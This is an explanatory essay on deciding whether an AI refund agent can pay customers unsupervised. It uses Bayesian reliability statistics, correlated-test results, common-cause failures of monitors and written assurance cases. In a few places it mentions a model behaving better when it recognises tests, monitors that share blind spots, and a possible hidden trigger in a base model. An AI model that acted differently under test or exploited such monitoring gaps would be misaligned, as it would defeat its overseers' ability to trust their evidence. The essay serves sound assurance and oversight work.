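Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to pay customers without a clerk checking each payment. The manager must decide whether to allow this using the supplier's provenance record, the results of several kinds of test and a log of past failures. She can use Bayes's rule to combine evidence about the same claim. A written reliability case records the result and the assumptions behind it.

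### What the same tests prove about different systems

In its simplest form, Bayes's rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its chance if the claim is false).

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the agent's probability of failure on demand is either 1 in 10,000, which the manager would accept, or 1 in 1,000, which she wouldn't. The agent has a 74 percent chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure if the lower value is correct, and a 5 percent chance if the higher one is. A clean run therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower value by about 15.

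| Confidence before the tests | Odds before | Odds after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 134 to 1 | 99% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1.7 to 1 | 62% |

The tests are the same in every row, but the manager ends up nearly certain in the first and still doubtful in the last, so she needs a good reason for her starting figure, which statisticians call the prior. A long record of failures in the supplier's earlier models would lower it, and a simple safeguard outside the model could raise it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a safety subsystem that stops a self-driving car. It does not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The shop's equivalent is a payment tool that rejects any refund above $200 that the manager has not approved.

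The likelihood ratio also shows which evidence is worth collecting. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, require evidence to distinguish a claim from its negation. A valid signature on the model's files doesn't do this for the claim that the agent rarely makes mistakes, because an error-prone model's files can be signed too. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the odds barely change.

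The signature and the hash still matter because they connect the tests to the model in use. Suppose the manager's confidence has risen from 50 percent to 94 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the shop's server runs a different model, in which she would have only 50 percent confidence. Her overall confidence is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 50, or just under 90 percent. A matching hash brings it back to 94 percent. This is one reason *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls for a closer look at both the relevance and the provenance of evidence.

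The manager shouldn't multiply the attack test's result into the same odds, because reliability with ordinary customers and resistance to fraudsters are separate claims. Strong evidence for the first can't make up for weak evidence for the second.

### The least favourable prior

A failure rate can take any value, so the textbook method requires a curve showing how likely the manager thinks each value is. Few people could defend such a curve. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors often pick one for mathematical convenience, and that the choice can heavily affect the conclusion when tests show few or no failures.

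Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for what she is willing to assert. It considers every prior that fits her assertions and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the tests. Suppose the manager asserts only that she is 90 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and she wants to claim that it is below 1 in 1,000. Call these two values ε and b, and her 90 percent θ. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 percent exactly at ε, because that is the good value least likely to produce a clean run. It puts the other 10 percent just above b, because that is the bad value most likely to produce one. After n clean tests, her confidence is at least

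θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With 3,000 tests, this gives the first row of the table. The 99 percent is therefore a worst case if the 90 percent is defensible and the tests are independent. The same formula produced the 69 million and 476 million miles for self-driving cars.

The method cannot support a claim stronger than the assertion it starts from. The manager has said nothing about values below 1 in 10,000, so even a million tests without a failure would not support "below 1 in 20,000". In practice, she would consider whether she could defend a stronger assertion.

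### Doubts about independence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend the method to an assessor who isn't sure that the tests are independent. Their model adds a second unknown, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If this equals the ordinary failure probability, the tests are independent. If it equals 1, every test repeats the result of the first, and an agent that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 99.9 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests, compared with 5 percent if the tests are independent.

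Suppose the manager keeps her 90 percent figure but allows a 1 percent chance that successes and failures cluster. In the worst case, that entire 1 percent is the chance that the agent is bad and its tests all give the same result.

| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with the 1 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 97.1% |
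| 30,000 | over 99.99% | 82% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.4% |

Counterintuitively, more clean tests should lower her confidence. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, so a clean record is better explained by the tests being uninformative. The agent might also be far better than 1 in 10,000, but she has not asserted that, and a conservative analysis should not assume it.

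Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall when they used the target for a safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. They suggest that a clean record can mislead because the test cases are too easy or because the oracle, which judges the test results, misses failures. With AI, a clean record can also mislead because the model recognises tests and behaves better during them.

Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the failure probability that an assessor has to allow for. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a system that has passed 100,000 tests and an assessor who wants 99 percent confidence in an upper limit on its failure probability. The limit is 4.7 in 100,000 if she is certain that the tests are independent, but 1 in 10, more than 2,000 times as high, if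 she gives positive correlation a prior probability of just 0.35 percent. These are worst cases, and an assessor with doubts could justify a lower limit if she could assert more than this. But an assessor who reports only the first figure is assuming independence, which she probably hasn't checked.

The same paper identifies cases in which further testing can't help. If an assessor has seen a few isolated failures and is at least as confident that outcomes are positively correlated as that the system meets its engineering goal, her conservative confidence stays at zero no matter how many successes follow. She therefore needs other evidence before she starts testing.

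There are two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to use a system simple enough that it may have no faults at all, such as some reactor shutdown software. Clean tests then can't undermine confidence. If the manager were 90 percent confident that the system had no faults, her confidence would level off at about 98.9 percent instead of collapsing. Salako and Zhao don't expect driving software to qualify, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. A language model is no more likely to qualify, but a few lines of code that enforce a payment limit might.

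The second way out is to observe a failure. One failure among many successes proves that the tests don't all repeat a single result, so confidence can approach certainty, though only after many more tests. The shop can get part of this benefit by running a deliberately broken copy of the agent through the same tests. If the grader catches the errors, a faulty grader becomes a less likely explanation for the clean record.

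### When checks fail together

Dependence also weakens backup checks. If two monitors each miss 5 percent of wrongful payments and their misses are independent, both miss 0.25 percent of them (0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as an order record that is wrong in the database both of them read. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a standard engineering formula for this. Let q be the miss rate and γ the share of misses with a common cause. The common part is c = γq, here 0.5 percent. The rest of each monitor's misses occur independently at a rate of r = (q − c)/(1 − c), about 4.5 percent. Both monitors miss a payment with probability

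c + (1 − c)r²,

which is about 0.7 percent, nearly three times the independent figure. If the common cause also affects a third monitor with the same miss rate, adding that monitor only lowers the figure to 0.51 percent. With full independence it would be 0.0125 percent. Someone who knows nothing about the dependence can say only that the monitors jointly miss at most 5 percent.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic evidence that separately written programs don't necessarily fail independently. Students at two universities each wrote an anti-missile program, 27 in all, without discussing it with one another. Six programs never failed in the tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, yet on some inputs eight failed at once. This may be partly because people find the same things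 hard. When asked which parts had caused them the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the entrance test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different.

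Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387, so much of the gain comes from protection against picking that program. Voting doesn't help when two of the three programs make the same mistake, because the wrong answer then has the majority.

Agents that run on the same model are much more likely to fail together. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one agent hand its work to another in 6,000 tasks, with both running on the same Mistral model. The first agent failed on 39.4 percent of tasks and the second on 37.2 percent. Both failed on 36.3 percent, which is nine out of ten of the tasks where either failed. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 percent.

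A bad handoff could explain some of this dependence, since the second agent works from what the first gives it. But the pattern also appeared in two other arrangements, in which the agents never saw each other's work. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the dependence, but whether that model came from a different company made no consistent difference. Even with models from different companies, both agents failed on 33 percent of tasks, compared with the 14 percent expected if their failures were independent. Some tasks are probably hard for every model tested, as some parts of the anti-missile program were for every student.

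The practical remedy is to measure joint failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the lowest reliability consistent with how often agents succeed together, allowing for chance. In one set of 717 tasks, four agents all succeeded on 53 percent. Data on pairs of agents supported a guaranteed minimum of only 25 percent. Adding data on groups of three raised that minimum to 41 percent without any new tests.

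The program that counts the agents' votes can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and the agents outvote the right answer with probability Φ, the whole system fails with probability v + (1 − v)Φ, which is never below v. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read hazard warnings from chemical safety pages. On pages with several warnings, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one made 7 in 69 and the worst made 30 in 70. Their majority vote made one error in 70. Voting protected against the weaker models' errors, but the experiment covered only nine substances, so it can't show whether voting is better than using the best model alone.

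Separate pieces of evidence can share a cause of error. If one model grades the ordinary tests, the stress tests and the live monitoring, any kind of failure it can't detect will be missing from all three sets of results. The results will appear to confirm one another, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the same grading error as three independent pieces of evidence that the system is reliable.

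### The parts of a written case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems for a British defence laboratory. They build a case from three elements. A claim is an assertion about the system, evidence is the factual basis, and an argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the person writing the case breaks it down until evidence can support or refute each part.

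A reliability case can include defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a log entry that shows an unapproved payment. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that the grader can't see approvals. Writing defeaters down makes the case's author answer them and gives reviewers specific doubts to check first.

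Pan and colleagues offer a simpler form with headings for intended function, envelope, definition of failure, metrics, tests, monitoring, and the limits of the case. They fill it in for California's self-driving cars and say the same headings suit agents. The table adapts their form to the refund agent and adds rows for provenance and open doubts. The shop's first test found 15 cases of unapproved payments or wrongly opened accounts in 500 runs, so suppose it has since built limits into its tools and tested again.

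| Part | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide refund requests, pay those that qualify, and pass unclear ones to a clerk |
| Operating envelope | The shop's own customers, writing in English; no outside sellers |
| Failure | A payment without the required approval, or access to another customer's account, even if the final decision is right |
| Claim | Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 requests |
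| Provenance | The hash of the model on the server matches the tested one; the supplier names its base model but gives few details of the training data |
| Ordinary tests | 3,000 requests drawn at random from recent ones, with no failures |
| Stress tests | No failures when the payment service was slow or returned nothing; the payment tool rejected every second refund and every unapproved one above $200 |
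| Attack tests | Five testers, 200 hours in total, no unauthorised refund |
| Monitoring | A nightly program compares payments with approvals and counts failures per request |
| Open doubts | A hidden trigger in the base model; attackers who know the agent's instructions; account access that the grader overlooks |

The ordinary tests alone support the claim at 95 percent confidence under the 3/p rule. The tool limits justify a higher prior for the part of the claim about unapproved payments but give much less support to the part about account access, so a careful author would split the claim in two. The case also doesn't cover how often the agent wrongly refuses a refund, which matters to customers and would need a separate claim.

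### What each change invalidates

Pan and colleagues' rule of retesting whatever a change affects is easier to follow if the reliability case lists in advance which evidence each kind of change would invalidate.

| Evidence | New model | New prompt | New refund policy or documents | New tool or permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and supplier's record | Expires | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| 3,000 ordinary requests | Expires | Expires | Expires for affected requests | Expires |
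| Slow and empty replies | Expires | Expires | Mostly stands | Expires |
| 200 hours of attacks | Expires | Expires | Expires if outsiders can edit the documents | Expires |
| Limits in the payment tool | Stands | Stands | Stands unless the limits change | Expires if it affects payments |
| Failure rate in service | New count | New count | New count | New count |

The test result for the payment limits stays valid through the most changes because the test never involved the model. A shop that expects to change models every few months therefore has a practical reason to put its most important protections in ordinary software.

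A strict reading is easy to follow for the ordinary requests, which a program can rerun overnight after every edit to the prompt, but expensive for the attack test, because the shop has to hire people to run it. The shop might replay old attacks after a small edit and hire people again only for a new model or tool, but the case should then make a weaker claim about attackers. Some evidence also goes out of date when the shop changes nothing, because attacks and customers' requests change.

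Expired results can still inform the next prior. In the two-value example, reaching 99 percent confidence in a new model takes about 2,700 clean tests if the prior is 90 percent and about 5,100 if it is 50 percent. Salako and Zhao describe related methods for an assessor who has evidence that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces.

An agent that keeps memories or revises its own instructions changes without anyone deciding to change it. Pan and colleagues would treat each update the agent keeps as a repair, with a version number, independent testing and a comparison of failures before and after. They would also have a person confirm the important updates. This is manageable if the agent updates itself weekly, but if it writes to its memory after every customer, the shop would probably have to limit what a memory can affect.

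### Whether the engineering methods transfer

Pan and colleagues can point out that almost every tool in this calculation is older than language models. They argue that engineers can start with the existing statistical methods and reinterpret the terms. They support this with examples beyond the Californian data. In one, researchers attacked an image classifier while retraining it and tracked its failures with models built for conventional software. In another, researchers injected errors into the simulated perception system of a car. Reliability engineers already know how to describe dependence between components, and here a model in which an error in one module could trigger errors in others fitted the results better than models that treated the modules as independent.

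On this view, data on agents in use is missing, and another list of AI risks won't supply it. Companies are already deploying agents, so reporting a rough failure rate along with its limits is more useful than waiting for a perfect theory.

Assurance researchers reply that a failure rate is only as reliable as the premises behind it, and that more testing often can't check those premises. Examples are that the tests resemble real use, that the grader would notice a failure, and that the model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must follow if the supporting claims are true. Any gap then appears as a further claim that needs evidence. In a 2024 paper cited in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), they argue that no single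 measurement can capture confidence. Salako and Zhao's calculation may be the best support for this side, although it is itself statistical. In it, a doubt of a third of one percent about a premise largely cancelled the value of 100,000 tests.

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) adds a reason why the problem may be worse for AI. Engineers rely on much unspoken knowledge about what a system is for and what would count as a mistake. Little of that knowledge reaches the digital record, so AI models represent it only weakly. A shop's definition of failure can also leave out such knowledge. For example, the shop may not write down that its agent shouldn't refund one customer by cancelling another's order until the agent has done it.

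Both approaches have weaknesses. None of Pan and colleagues' worked examples involves an agent that uses tools. They accept that most of the recent agent studies are preprints with simulated tasks or invented faults, and that nobody has measured how much their recommended controls reduce failures in real use. Written arguments can be persuasive but unsound, and somebody still has to judge when the remaining doubts are small enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues expect that judgement to be qualitative in many cases, and call the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic".

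*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. It notes that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the probabilities their method gives for high-level claims mean little in absolute terms and are suitable only for comparison. The manager could use such numbers to choose between two designs for her agent, but not to decide whether either was good enough to work without a clerk.

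The two positions overlap, since Pan and colleagues also want a written case and Bloomfield and Rushby also calculate probabilities. They differ over how much the case can rely on a measured failure rate, and the answer probably depends on the system. Pan and colleagues' position suits the refund agent better, because the task is narrow and the shop can sample real requests, define the worst failures precisely and block many of them with ordinary code. For a general-purpose agent, nobody knows the mix of requests in advance, so there is no single failure rate to estimate, and the case has to rely mostly on the argument about design, limits and oversight.

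Neither side can yet tell the manager whether to spend her next $10,000 on more ordinary tests, another week of attacks or a closer look at the model's origins. *Correctness, confidence, and context* argues that the field has never worked out the relative merits of its methods, and expresses the hope that generative AI will finally force it to.
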